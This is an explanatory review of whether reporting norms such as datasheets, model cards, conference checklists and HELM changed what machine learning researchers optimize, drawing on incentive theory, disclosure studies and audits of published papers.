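# Did Multi-Metric Reporting Norms Change What Machine Learning Researchers Optimize?

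## What the reporting norms ask for and what would count as success

Machine learning researchers build programs, called models, that learn a task from examples, and they have long compared models by how often they get the task right. A typical paper introduces a method, runs it on a benchmark (a shared set of test questions) and reports a higher score than the previous one. Here, "accuracy" means any such headline score. From 2018 onward, researchers and conference organizers tried to widen what people report. They proposed standard documents to accompany models and datasets, added questionnaires to the submission process, made authors discuss social consequences, and built test suites that score each model on several properties. These are multi-metric reporting norms, which are expectations or rules that authors or developers report properties besides accuracy, such as fairness, energy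 use, robustness (how well performance holds up when inputs change) or the reproducibility of the study itself.

It is fairly easy to find out whether researchers complied, but much harder to find out whether they now try to improve different things. A team might train ten versions of a model, keep the most accurate one, write the paper, and fill in a form about its limitations on the evening of the deadline. The form may be complete and honest, but the team would have kept the same model without it. This is ceremonial compliance, meeting a rule on paper while the underlying work goes on as before, and nobody can distinguish it from a real change in priorities by reading the finished forms. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the papers behind the two best-known documents, model cards and datasheets, have more than 2,000 citations each, and that Hugging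 Face, a large public site for sharing models, has adopted model cards. That is good evidence that people like the idea of documentation, but it doesn't show whether documentation changed what they optimize.

### Documents for datasets and models

The datasheet came first. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets*, taking the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and test results. They circulated a draft on 23 March 2018 and published the journal version in 2021. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should and should not use it for, and who will maintain it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts over fifty questions. It also describes two related proposals from 2018: data statements, for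 language data, and dataset nutrition labels, which concentrate on numerical summaries.

Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers and did not intend them as a checklist. They also opposed automating the process, because they wanted creators to read every question before collecting any data, while plans could still change. Product teams at two large American technology companies tested early versions. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the authors moved those questions into the other sections.

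A model card does the same job for a trained model, in one or two pages. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, posted the proposal in October 2018 and presented it the following January. Their template has nine sections:

- model details
- intended use
- factors that might affect performance
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
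- caveats and recommendations

The quantitative part is the most demanding because it calls for disaggregated evaluation, meaning results for each group or type of input instead of one average. In the sample card for a smile detector, the share of mistakes among faces the model labeled as smiling was much higher for older men than for other groups, which an overall score would have hidden.

Both documents were voluntary. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones.

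### Forms that conferences made authors fill in

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at annual conferences, whose organizers decide what a submission must contain. This gives organizers leverage that the inventors of datasheets and model cards lacked. The first to use it was NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the field's most prestigious. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the conference's reproducibility checklist. The organizers tried it out on the final versions of 2018 papers, then made it obligatory in 2019, both at submission in May and for final versions in October. Researchers answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for items such as a clear description of the algorithm, a link to the code, the number of samples and error bars, and "no" was a valid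 answer. Under a separate policy, releasing code was "expected but not enforced".

Natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, followed a year later. The 2020 *Call for Papers* for EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, included a checklist covering computing infrastructure, running time, the number of parameters, the search for good settings, and details of the data. Authors had to answer every question but did not have to meet the criteria. Reviewers saw the answers and had to assess reproducibility. According to the *Reproducibility FAQs* for ACL 2021, a sister conference, authors had to complete the checklist to submit a paper but did not have to address its items in the paper.

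NeurIPS turned to social consequences in its *Call For Papers* (2020), which required a statement of the work's "potential broader impact", covering both positive and negative outcomes. The section did not count toward the page limit. In its advice to authors, NeurIPS (2020) said that no paper would be rejected solely because of this section. Researchers doing very theoretical work could write that it was not applicable, and NeurIPS supplied a sentence for them to use: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". The call also let organizers reject a paper for ethical problems in the work itself, such as methods or data that reinforced unfair bias. An organizer told VentureBeat for *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) that ordinary reviewers were to judge only technical contributions, and that papers with possible ethical problems would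 go to a second set of reviewers. The previous year's organizers had also suggested making authors report a carbon footprint, but the 2020 call did not require it.

The separate statement was required for only one year. In March 2021 the program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), announced a broader form in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, and NeurIPS (2021) explained that the form consolidated the previous year's effort. NeurIPS (2026) still requires authors to complete the checklist but does not require a section on broader impacts. In its reviewer guidance (2026), it tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection.

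NLP organizers merged their own forms in the same year. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for several NLP conferences, had only encouraged authors to complete separate ethics and reproducibility checklists. From December 2021, it required them to complete a single Responsible NLP checklist, as it announced in *Arr Changes December* (2021). The checklist covers limitations and risks, the use of existing data and code, computing budgets, and the treatment of human annotators; a later revision added AI assistants. Under the current rules in ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, an author who answers "yes" must point to the relevant section of the paper, and one who answers "no" must explain why. A justified "no" is not grounds for rejection, but papers that systematically omit the pointers and explanations are rejected before review. Since 2025 the answers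 have also been public alongside accepted papers, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

The last norm came from HELM, a holistic evaluation suite that scores the same models on several properties across many tasks. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2023, first posted in November 2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues ran 30 language models through 16 core scenarios and, where possible, scored each for accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. HELM put no duty on authors. It is a third-party report, published by someone other than the models' developers, whereas a model card is usually a first-party one.

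| Date | Norm | What authors or developers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Datasheets | Nothing (voluntary) |
| October 2018 | Model cards | Nothing (voluntary) |
| May 2019 | NeurIPS reproducibility checklist | Answer every item; "no" allowed |
| June 2020 | EMNLP reproducibility checklist | Answer every item; no need to meet the criteria |
| June 2020 | NeurIPS broader impact statement | Include a section; "not applicable" allowed |
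| March 2021 | NeurIPS paper checklist | Answer every item; "no" allowed |
| December 2021 | Responsible NLP checklist | Answer every item; a "no" needs a reason |
| November 2022 | HELM | Nothing (outsiders do the measuring) |

None of these norms set a level of fairness, robustness or energy use that a paper had to meet, and even the strictest only required authors to answer its questions.

### What the founders hoped for

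Liang and colleagues had the most ambitious aim, since they hoped to influence research goals. Their paper begins "Benchmarks orient AI" and argues that benchmarks give the research community directions in which to improve. They wanted to measure every property on the same tasks so that the others would not be "second-class citizens to accuracy". Mitchell and colleagues were more concerned with how people choose and develop models. They wanted people to compare candidate models on ethical grounds as well as on "traditional evaluation metrics", and they expected developers to use other teams' model cards when deciding how to train their own systems.

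The other aims are softer. Gebru and colleagues mainly wanted to "encourage careful reflection" among dataset creators and to give dataset users the facts they need. Pineau and colleagues described a program to raise standards for "how we conduct, communicate, and evaluate machine learning research", which covers how research is done as well as how it is reported. NeurIPS introduced the impact statement "to provide a balanced perspective", and ACL Rolling Review intended its checklist "to inform and educate". So if research goals have not changed, that counts heavily against HELM by its founders' own standard, but hardly at all against the impact statement.

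An example from the model card paper shows how hard it is to credit a reporting norm with an improvement. Mitchell and colleagues drew up a card for two versions of a classifier that detects toxic comments. The first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth performed much more evenly across such terms. Users had noticed the problem, and the developers had worked on it, before anyone wrote the card, so the card did not cause the improvement, although showing both sets of results together can make it look that way. Mitchell and colleagues suggested only that routine cards might help teams catch such problems earlier.

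### What it means for a field to optimize something

In a single training run, "optimize" means that an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a numerical error. A research field has no such number, so for a field the word refers to what researchers do. They tune models by trying out settings and keeping those that raise some score. They choose which of several trained models to publish or release. Over years, they also take up some topics and leave others alone. One of these habits can change without the others. A field might gain a thriving specialty in fairness while everyone outside it goes on tuning for accuracy as before, which seems like a partial change.

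Five levels help to sort the evidence.

| Level | Observable sign | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Authors mention the property in a paper, card or form | Audits of documents |
| Measured | Authors give a number and explain how they got it | Audits; content analysis of papers |
| Used to choose | Authors keep one model over another because of the property | Methods sections, interviews, experiments |
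| Rewarded | Work that does better on the property gets higher review scores, more citations or more users | Submission, review and citation data |
| Pursued | Groups start projects whose main aim is to improve the property | Trends in research topics, set against a comparison group |

Calibration makes a good test case because it has a precise definition. It is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 sentences a 0.7 probability of being toxic, about 700 of them should be toxic. To measure it, an evaluator sorts a model's predictions by confidence, divides them into bins, and finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

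ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Liang and colleagues give an example with eight predictions in two bins. The four least confident predictions have an average confidence of 0.15, but half of them are right, so the gap is 0.35. The four most confident average 0.85 and three are right, so the gap is 0.10. Because the bins are the same size, the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.225, where a perfect score would be zero.

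For calibration, a developer who warns on a model card that users should not take the confidence scores at face value has reached the level of disclosure. If the developer also reports an ECE of 0.225 on a named test set, they have reached the next level, measurement. They probably did so unprompted, since neither the model card template nor EMNLP's 2020 checklist has an item for calibration.

The third level requires a team to use the metric in a decision. Suppose one model is right 84% of the time with an ECE of 0.15, and another is right 83% of the time with an ECE of 0.03. A team that releases the second has used calibration to choose. Outsiders will rarely see this happen, because rejected models tend to go unreported. A few items on the forms come close to covering such choices. Mitchell and colleagues recommended that developers list their error rates and explain which ones they "prioritized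 during development and why". The EMNLP checklist had an item on the criterion authors used to select among settings, and the organizers gave accuracy as the example.

Reward comes from other people, as it would if reviewers scored the paper on the second model higher, or more users picked that model, because of its calibration. A reward for merely including an ECE is weaker, because it depends on reporting the number and not on the result. At the fifth level, a group spends a year on a method for lowering calibration error and presents the lower error as its main finding.

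Statisticians and forecasters were already writing about calibration in the 1970s and 1980s. Liang and colleagues checked conferences' calls for papers to see which properties each community studied. They found uncertainty and calibration listed at NeurIPS and similar general conferences, but not at the main NLP conferences. A property can therefore be a research goal in one community while authors in a neighboring one do not even disclose it, so properties do not always move through the levels in order. Finding many papers on calibration today would also be weak evidence of HELM's influence. More useful evidence would be a rise after 2022 in the places where the topic had been missing.

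Most of the available evidence is at lower levels. Document audits show what authors disclosed and measured, and sometimes a little more. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, also found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Downloads are a kind of reward, but in this case the reward is for having a card, which may have nothing to do with how fair or robust the model is. Conference records provide more direct evidence about reward. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) uses 10,405 checklist responses from four conferences and, for two of them, reviewers' scores. Several other conferences, including the computer vision meeting CVPR, give authors a checklist but do not collect the answers, so they have no such record.

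Few study designs can show whether reporting norms changed what researchers pursued. A researcher would have to know what groups would have worked on if nobody had asked them to report anything extra. NeurIPS and EMNLP each introduced their forms for all authors at once, so neither conference had an unaffected group for comparison. Even with the data from the 2019 program, Pineau and colleagues wrote that they had no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of the work, which is a more modest question than whether its goals had changed.

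## Why disclosure might or might not change research goals

Nobody can observe what researchers would have worked on without the new forms, so it helps to decide beforehand what to expect if the forms work and if they don't. Economists and sociologists have long studied similar rules in schools, restaurants, factories and hospitals, and their theories lead to different predictions.

### How researchers divide their effort

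Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some of them are easy to measure. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, but opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of whatever the test covered. The paper showed how such neglect could happen. A bonus for one task draws attention away from the others, so an employer who values the unmeasured tasks may do best to pay a fixed wage.

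A machine learning researcher faces a similar choice. Suppose the researcher has one unit of effort to split between accuracy (a) and a second property such as calibration (s), so that a + s = 1, and wants to make this total as large as possible:

w_a√a + w_s√s

The weights w_a and w_s are the rewards for each property, including publications, jobs and the researcher's own satisfaction. The square roots build in diminishing returns, because the first week of work on a problem usually achieves more than the tenth. At the best split, a little more effort brings the same extra reward on either side, which means that w_a/√a = w_s/√s. Rearranging gives the share of effort that goes to the second property:

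s = w_s² / (w_a² + w_s²)

| Reward for accuracy (w_a) | Reward for the second property (w_s) | Share of effort on the second property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 20% |

On a project of 200 working days, a 1% share is two days, which might be enough to fill in a checklist and run one extra test. A 20% share is 40 days, enough for some real research. If a reporting rule leaves w_s at 0.1, the researcher's best split stays at 1%, regardless of the form's length.

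Reporting could still matter by raising w_s. Reviewers can reward a low calibration error only if they see it. Reporting might also increase the researcher's own interest, which is roughly what Gebru and colleagues hoped their fifty questions about a dataset would do. But the formula squares the rewards, so doubling a small one from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only about six days to the project. A change of that size would probably be hard to detect in publication records, so a study that finds no effect may have missed a small one.

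Rewarding accuracy less also reaches 20%, as the last row of the table shows. Holmstrom and Milgrom emphasized that employers can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by cutting the rewards for competing tasks. None of the reporting norms was designed to reduce the reward for accuracy. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Position*, where they urged conferences to publish good ideas that fail to beat the best existing score. They argue that reviewers use predictive performance as an easily measured stand-in for a paper's worth, so researchers avoid projects that might not improve performance. If they are right, w_a is high, but they did not measure the effect they describe, and they admit at the outset that reviewers had rejected some of their own papers for uncompetitive results.

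Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model predicts a more extreme result than the square-root example. It assumes that an hour of work is equally burdensome whichever task it goes to, so once the measured task carries a bonus, the worker ignores the unmeasured one entirely. The outcome is better when work on one task makes another easier, because rewarding the first then helps both. Something similar may happen with robustness and fairness, since models' scores on both tended to rise with accuracy in HELM. Better robustness scores therefore don't prove that anyone worked on robustness.

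The example also leaves out that different people can take on different tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a firm should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. By that logic, a separate specialty in fairness might make sense even if everyone else ignored the subject. But a firm can choose what its specialists work on and use their results, whereas nobody assigns jobs across a research field.

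### What leaderboards leave out

Leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a shared test, are one reason the reward for accuracy is so large. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) treats both leaderboards and the people who use models as consumers, each with a utility function that assigns a number to the benefit they get from a model. A leaderboard's utility depends only on the model's rank, while a person's may also depend on its size, speed, energy use, robustness and fairness.

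They identified three mismatches between what leaderboards reward and what users value. Any gain in accuracy can help a user, but it counts on a leaderboard only if the model moves up a place. Users pay to run a model, but most leaderboards leave that cost out of their rankings. Better performance on unfamiliar text, or more equal treatment of groups, improves a model's ranking only if the test measures it.

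Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give an example in which a very simple model is 78% accurate on a task, an older neural network is 81% accurate, and the leading model is 92% accurate. Many people might want a small, fast model that is 85% accurate, but its developer would get no recognition on the leaderboard. They saw this pattern on the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where most of the submitted models were large and more than 85% accurate.

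"Utility Is in the Eye of the User" proposes that leaderboards require developers to report model size, speed and energy use, so that users can rerank the models with their own weights. It argues that leaderboards have more leverage than conferences, partly because developers often submit models to a leaderboard first. However, the SNLI leaderboard already listed model size without using it in the ranking, and large models still dominated. This is a single case, and the models might have been even larger without the listing, but it weakens the case for relying on reporting alone.

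Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also acknowledged that developers had built cheaper models without encouragement from leaderboards. DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, was 40% smaller and 60% faster and kept 97% of BERT's language ability. Developers made such models because lower costs are useful in themselves. So if efficiency improves after reporting it becomes the norm, the norm may have had little to do with it. Gains in calibration or fairness are better evidence of a norm's effect when few users are paying for those qualities.

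### When readers act on what they learn

A list of model sizes helps only if people use it. Governments have more experience with this problem than machine learning conferences do. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung note that governments increasingly require disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. Conference organizers are in a similar position, since a single required level of fairness is unlikely to suit every submission.

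In *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004), Fung, Weil and colleagues describe how disclosure is supposed to work. A rule makes an organization publish information, readers notice it and change what they do, and the organization notices their response and changes too. The process can fail at any step. When readers make a choice, they need to have information they care about and can understand. The organization needs to see the response, understand its cause and have a reason to care.

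Fung and colleagues rated eight American disclosure systems by these effects. They judged three highly effective (company accounts, restaurant hygiene grades and banks' mortgage lending), three moderately effective (nutrition labels, toxic pollution reports and workplace chemical hazards) and two ineffective (medical errors and notices of plant closures). They had chosen mature, well-studied systems with strong legal backing, so the success rate is probably higher than it would be for disclosure systems in general. Fung, Graham and Weil later examined eighteen policies for their book *Full Disclosure* (2007) and called such policies "frequently ineffective or counterproductive".

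The health benefits of restaurant hygiene grades, a favorite example among advocates of disclosure, are disputed. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) used more years of data and found that admissions were already falling as a huge salmonella outbreak in Southern California, which began before the grades were introduced, faded. Using the original method, they also found the same "effect" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding that admissions fell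 relative to the rest of California, but found the fall insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on customers and inspection scores, so those findings are unaffected, and restaurants may well have cleaned up in response to the grades. But the dispute shows how comparing the number of fairness papers before and after 2020 could mislead, because a rise that was already under way can easily look like the result of a new rule.

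In machine learning, reviewers seem to be the readers most likely to make disclosure change research goals, because they can see an author's answers while deciding on a paper, and authors care a great deal about their scores. But organizers often discouraged reviewers from reacting to the answers, as NeurIPS did with its impact statement and its checklist. Although a reviewer might lower a score anyway, the rules give authors little reason to worry about that.

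People choosing a model on a site such as Hugging Face can read its card first, as diners can read a restaurant's grade in its window. But they can't easily compare two cards whose developers picked different tests and groups. The developer sees how many people downloaded the model but has little idea why. Fung and colleagues describe the same difficulty for food companies, where a manufacturer might blame falling sales of a sugary cereal on a competitor's advertising when shoppers actually wanted something healthier.

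Rival labs understand the scores better than most users do, and HELM tested their models in the same way, so they could respond to one another's results without waiting for customers to complain. But a lab may lose nothing if its model is poorly calibrated, in which case its staff can find the results interesting without changing what they work on.

Companies sometimes change their behavior before readers can respond to a disclosure. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first disclosures, and food companies introduced healthier products before labels became compulsory. Disclosure can also help people inside an organization who already wanted a change, as Fung and colleagues suggest for safety and environmental managers. A fairness team might use a forthcoming model card to win an internal argument it had been losing, and outsiders would see only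 the improved model.

The closest precedent for a model card may be the safety sheet for a hazardous chemical. In one study, only about half of these sheets were even partially accurate in every section, and workers could generally understand about 60% of the information. Workers seldom used the sheets to protect themselves. Yet 30% of employers in a government survey had switched to safer chemicals, and the sheets became a useful way for chemical makers and the companies that bought from them to exchange information. Model cards might likewise help engineers at other companies more than they help the public.

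### When the paperwork stays separate from the work

If readers don't respond, authors may go on completing forms for years without changing anything else. Sociologists can explain this without assuming that anyone is dishonest. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organizations adopt offices, programs and procedures because society expects a proper organization to have them. These bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. They often get in its way, and enforcing them strictly would only expose the organization's inconsistencies.

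The usual solution is decoupling, or keeping the formal rules separate from daily work. Managers avoid close inspection, leave goals vague and let professionals sort out the practical problems. They also describe the work by category instead of by result. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients" and schools produce students instead of learning. Everyone assumes everyone else is acting in good faith. Outsiders cooperate too, because accrediting bodies and government agencies find it easier to accept credentials than to check results.

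This is where the idea of ceremonial compliance comes from, and it fits the conference forms rather well. On a checklist, authors report whether they discussed their work's limitations, which is much easier to confirm than whether the limitations are serious. ACL Rolling Review does inspect its forms, but an author can point to the correct section without having changed any experiments.

Still, Meyer and Rowan were writing about schools and hospitals, where people struggle to agree on what counts as a good result. Machine learning researchers measure their main results to a decimal place. They may therefore feel strong pressure to improve accuracy and a separate pressure to look responsible, the combination Meyer and Rowan expected to produce decoupling. Their theory is also easier to apply to a single lab than to a loose community of thousands of authors.

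Meyer and Rowan's decoupling theory and the divided-effort model both predict little change when rewards are low, but they differ on what happens when rewards or pressure increase. In the effort model, a larger reward for calibration leads researchers to work on calibration. Under decoupling, pressure to comply leads to better-written forms, and the people in charge find reasons not to check them. Meyer and Rowan did not claim that decoupling was bad overall. They thought that shared commitments and good faith might even make organizations more effective in the long run, which would be somewhat encouraging for the founders who mainly wanted authors to reflect.

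### When the number becomes the goal

If reviewers do start rewarding a property, researchers may improve the reported number without improving the property itself. This is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once authorities try to use them for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics: the more people rely on a number for decisions, the more others will corrupt it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

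A reported score can improve without anyone cheating, though. In the earlier calibration example, eight predictions in two bins gave an ECE of 0.225. If all eight go into one bin, their average confidence is 0.50 and their accuracy is 0.625 (five of eight correct), so the ECE falls to 0.125. The model hasn't changed, but its reported error has nearly halved because the overconfident and underconfident predictions partly cancel out.

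A developer can also get a perfect calibration score with a useless model. If 70% of the sentences in a test set are harmless, a classifier that labels every sentence harmless with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, even though it cannot distinguish toxic sentences from harmless ones. Accuracy would reveal the problem in this case, which is a good argument for reporting several metrics together. Anyone who rewards calibration also has to check the other metrics.

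Factories did much the same after the government made them publish their toxic releases. Some made "paper" reductions by changing how they estimated or defined the releases, while others switched to chemicals that were not on the list and might have been worse. Machine learning researchers have also gamed accuracy. Karl and colleagues list choosing a favorable dataset or even random seed among the ways to get a higher score. They also cite a review of 62 studies of covid-19 models, selected as the most promising from more than 2,000, which found that none of the models was of any clinical use.

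Rankings can put more pressure on people than separate reports do. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. Schools moved money toward things that might raise their position, and some placed applicants with weaker test scores in part-time programs that the ranking didn't count. Espeland and Sauder used the term "reactivity" for people changing their behavior because they are being measured. A model card creates much less of this pressure because it doesn't rank anyone. A suite with seven scores can create it by combining them into one ranking, but its builders then have to decide how to weigh fairness against accuracy.

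Gaming is bad for users, but it would be informative here because people rarely manipulate a number that nobody rewards. If researchers began tuning their models to look good on a published fairness test, the norm would at least have given them a reason to care about the score, and the remaining problem would be the quality of the test. An evaluator could check for gaming by running the models on new tests of the same property.

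### Predictions to test

| Theory | What the evidence should show if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Divided effort | Work on a property grows when its reward grows, and extra reporting alone changes little | Researchers shift substantial effort to a property after a reporting rule, with no increase in its reward |
| Leaderboard incentives | Properties that users pay for improve anyway; others lag until rankings include them | Properties that leaderboards list but do not rank improve as fast as ranked ones |
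| Disclosure with active readers | Change is greatest where readers can compare results and authors notice their response | Authors change nothing even where both conditions hold |
| Decoupling | Most authors complete the forms, but their answers have little connection with how they do the work | Authors can identify experiments or model choices that they changed because of a form |
| Goodhart's and Campbell's laws | Once a score earns rewards, it rises on the published test and much less on new tests of the same property | The gains carry over to tests that the developers had not seen |

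## What papers measure and praise

Papers are public, so researchers can test some of these predictions by counting what authors write, either by hand or with a language model. They choose a set of categories, read a sample of papers and record which categories appear. They can find out whether authors reported error bars or praised a method for its fairness, but rarely whether the authors chose which model to keep because of its fairness.

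### A baseline from before most of the norms

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another large general conference, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. A team of six read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, labeled more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities that authors presented as desirable, and identified 59 such values. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons.

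The team also graded how authors justified their projects. In 68% of the papers, the authors mentioned no social need. In 15%, they explained at least partly how the work met one, and in only 4% they did so rigorously. Authors referred to possible negative effects in just two of the 100 papers. They mentioned these effects in passing in the paper that introduced the language benchmark SuperGLUE, and discussed them in a paper about computer-generated fake news.

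The study is better read as a picture of what the founders of the reporting norms were reacting to than as evidence that the norms failed. Half the papers are a decade older than the first datasheet, and NeurIPS did not require an impact statement until 2020. The only conference form that could have affected any of these papers was the reproducibility checklist, which did not cover social harm. Repeating the study on papers from 2020 would produce a big jump in discussion of harm simply because NeurIPS required authors to write about it.

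The 84% for efficiency shows that influential authors already praised something besides accuracy before most of the norms arrived. But the category includes fast training, low memory use and needing less labeled data as well as saving energy, and most of these also help a researcher get better scores on a fixed budget.

Small differences between the percentages probably mean little, because readers agreed only moderately on which values a paper contained. Two readers labeled each paper in a 40% subset, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap between 96% for performance and zero for justice is far too large for this disagreement to explain.

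### What authors put in their results

An author can praise a quality in one sentence but needs an experiment to measure it, so results sections are probably better evidence of priorities. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, sampled 200 papers: 20 from each year of the NLP conference ACL from 2017 to 2021, 25 from each year of the computer vision conference CVPR from 2019 to 2021, and 25 from the 2021 meeting of MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. They read the papers themselves and recorded the metrics, the source of the test data and the use of statistics. Five papers evaluated no model, which left 195.

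| Papers that included | ACL (97) | CVPR (73) | MICCAI (25) | All (195) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data from the same source as the training data | 78 | 72 | 25 | 175 |
| Test data from a different source | 28 | 21 | 4 | 53 |
| A significance test | 24 | 0 | 7 | 31 |
| Error bars or similar | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |

Seventy-six papers reported accuracy, defined narrowly as the share of correct answers. Seventy-four reported F-scores or closely related measures of overlap, and many papers reported several metrics. Only 13% gave any kind of error bar, so readers of most papers could not tell whether a small improvement was luck.

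Robustness tests were more common than statistical reporting. Over a quarter of the papers tested a model on data from a different source, for example by training it on texts about earthquakes and testing it on texts about floods. Most computer vision papers did not, however, and some of those that did were about transferring a model from one setting to another, so they needed such a test anyway. Those papers are weak evidence that authors working on other topics had started testing for robustness.

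Hutchinson and colleagues found no fairness analyses in 195 papers, and few authors broke their results down by group or type of input. By a standard rule of thumb (3 divided by 195), up to about 1.5% of papers at these conferences could still have included a fairness analysis.

The study also has some large gaps. Its tally did not include fairness, so the absence of fairness was observed in reading the papers, not formally counted. All the metric categories concern the quality of predictions, so the tally did not record whether a paper reported calibration error, running time or energy use. Hutchinson and colleagues also pooled the years, so their results can't show whether papers changed when ACL required a reproducibility checklist in 2021. Even if counted separately, the 20 papers from that year would have been too few to reveal anything except a dramatic change.

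More recent evidence on fairness comes from *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), which compares surgical papers at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, in 2023 and 2025. The share that ignored fairness or bias was 89% in one year and 94% in the other. Surgical AI is a small specialty, but a model that works badly for some patients could hurt them.

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify the metrics used for yes/no classifiers in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among the relevant papers, accuracy appeared in 55.8% at ICML and 33.6% at CHIL, a conference on machine learning for health. AUC-ROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, appeared in 78.8% of the CHIL papers. Differences this large probably reflect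 each community's customs more than any conference form.

Accuracy was even more common (61.3%) at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Researchers who publish there presumably care about fairness, and they still report accuracy. So the metric's popularity can't show that researchers neglect everything else, and a decline wouldn't show that they had started to consider other goals.

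Flores and colleagues could not have found a rise in fairness or calibration metrics, because they looked at a single year and their instructions to the language model had no option for a fairness metric or for expected calibration error. They did look for the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened, which partly reflects calibration. They found it rare, but their count may be too low because the fixed list of metric names for the model's summary left it out. They checked only a handful of papers by hand.

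How good a new method looks also depends on which competing methods authors choose and how well they run them. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) extracted 27,723 results from 885 papers on machine learning for networks such as molecules or citation links. In 67.1% of the papers analyzed, at least one competing method got a significantly lower score than someone else had already published for it. Many authors also kept using old datasets with known flaws. On one of these, Cornell, 57.3% of papers contained no graph method that beat the best published result for a plain neural network that ignores the graph.

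An author could answer every checklist question about error bars and still make comparisons that unfairly favor the new method. The low scores could be due to carelessness or cynicism, and some of the mismatches may come from differences in test procedure. The conference checklists put little pressure on authors to make fair comparisons. According to *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of 22 common concerns about evaluation, neither the NeurIPS nor the ACL checklist has an item aimed at leaderboard practices.

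Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of fairness or calibration results in ordinary papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ACL. Such a count would be the most direct evidence of whether the norms changed what authors measure.

### What abstracts and introductions emphasize

There is more evidence on language than on measurements, because software can search for words. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, adapted Birhane and colleagues' approach to 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022. They settled on ten values:

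- performance
- novelty
- efficiency
- generalizability
- simplicity
- understanding
- usability
- openness, which includes reproducibility
- integrity, which covers fairness, bias, privacy and ethics
- implications for society

Two of them labeled 1,032 sentences by hand and used part of that set to build word lists for detecting each value. On held-out sentences, the lists achieved F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. The lists are decent for spotting broad trends but still make many errors.

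Seven of the ten values became more common in abstracts from AI subfields. The text doesn't name the seven or give the size of the increases, so it is hard to tell how far this supports the norms. But since only three values failed to rise, at least one of performance, novelty, efficiency and generalizability must have risen, so authors did not simply trade the old values for new ones.

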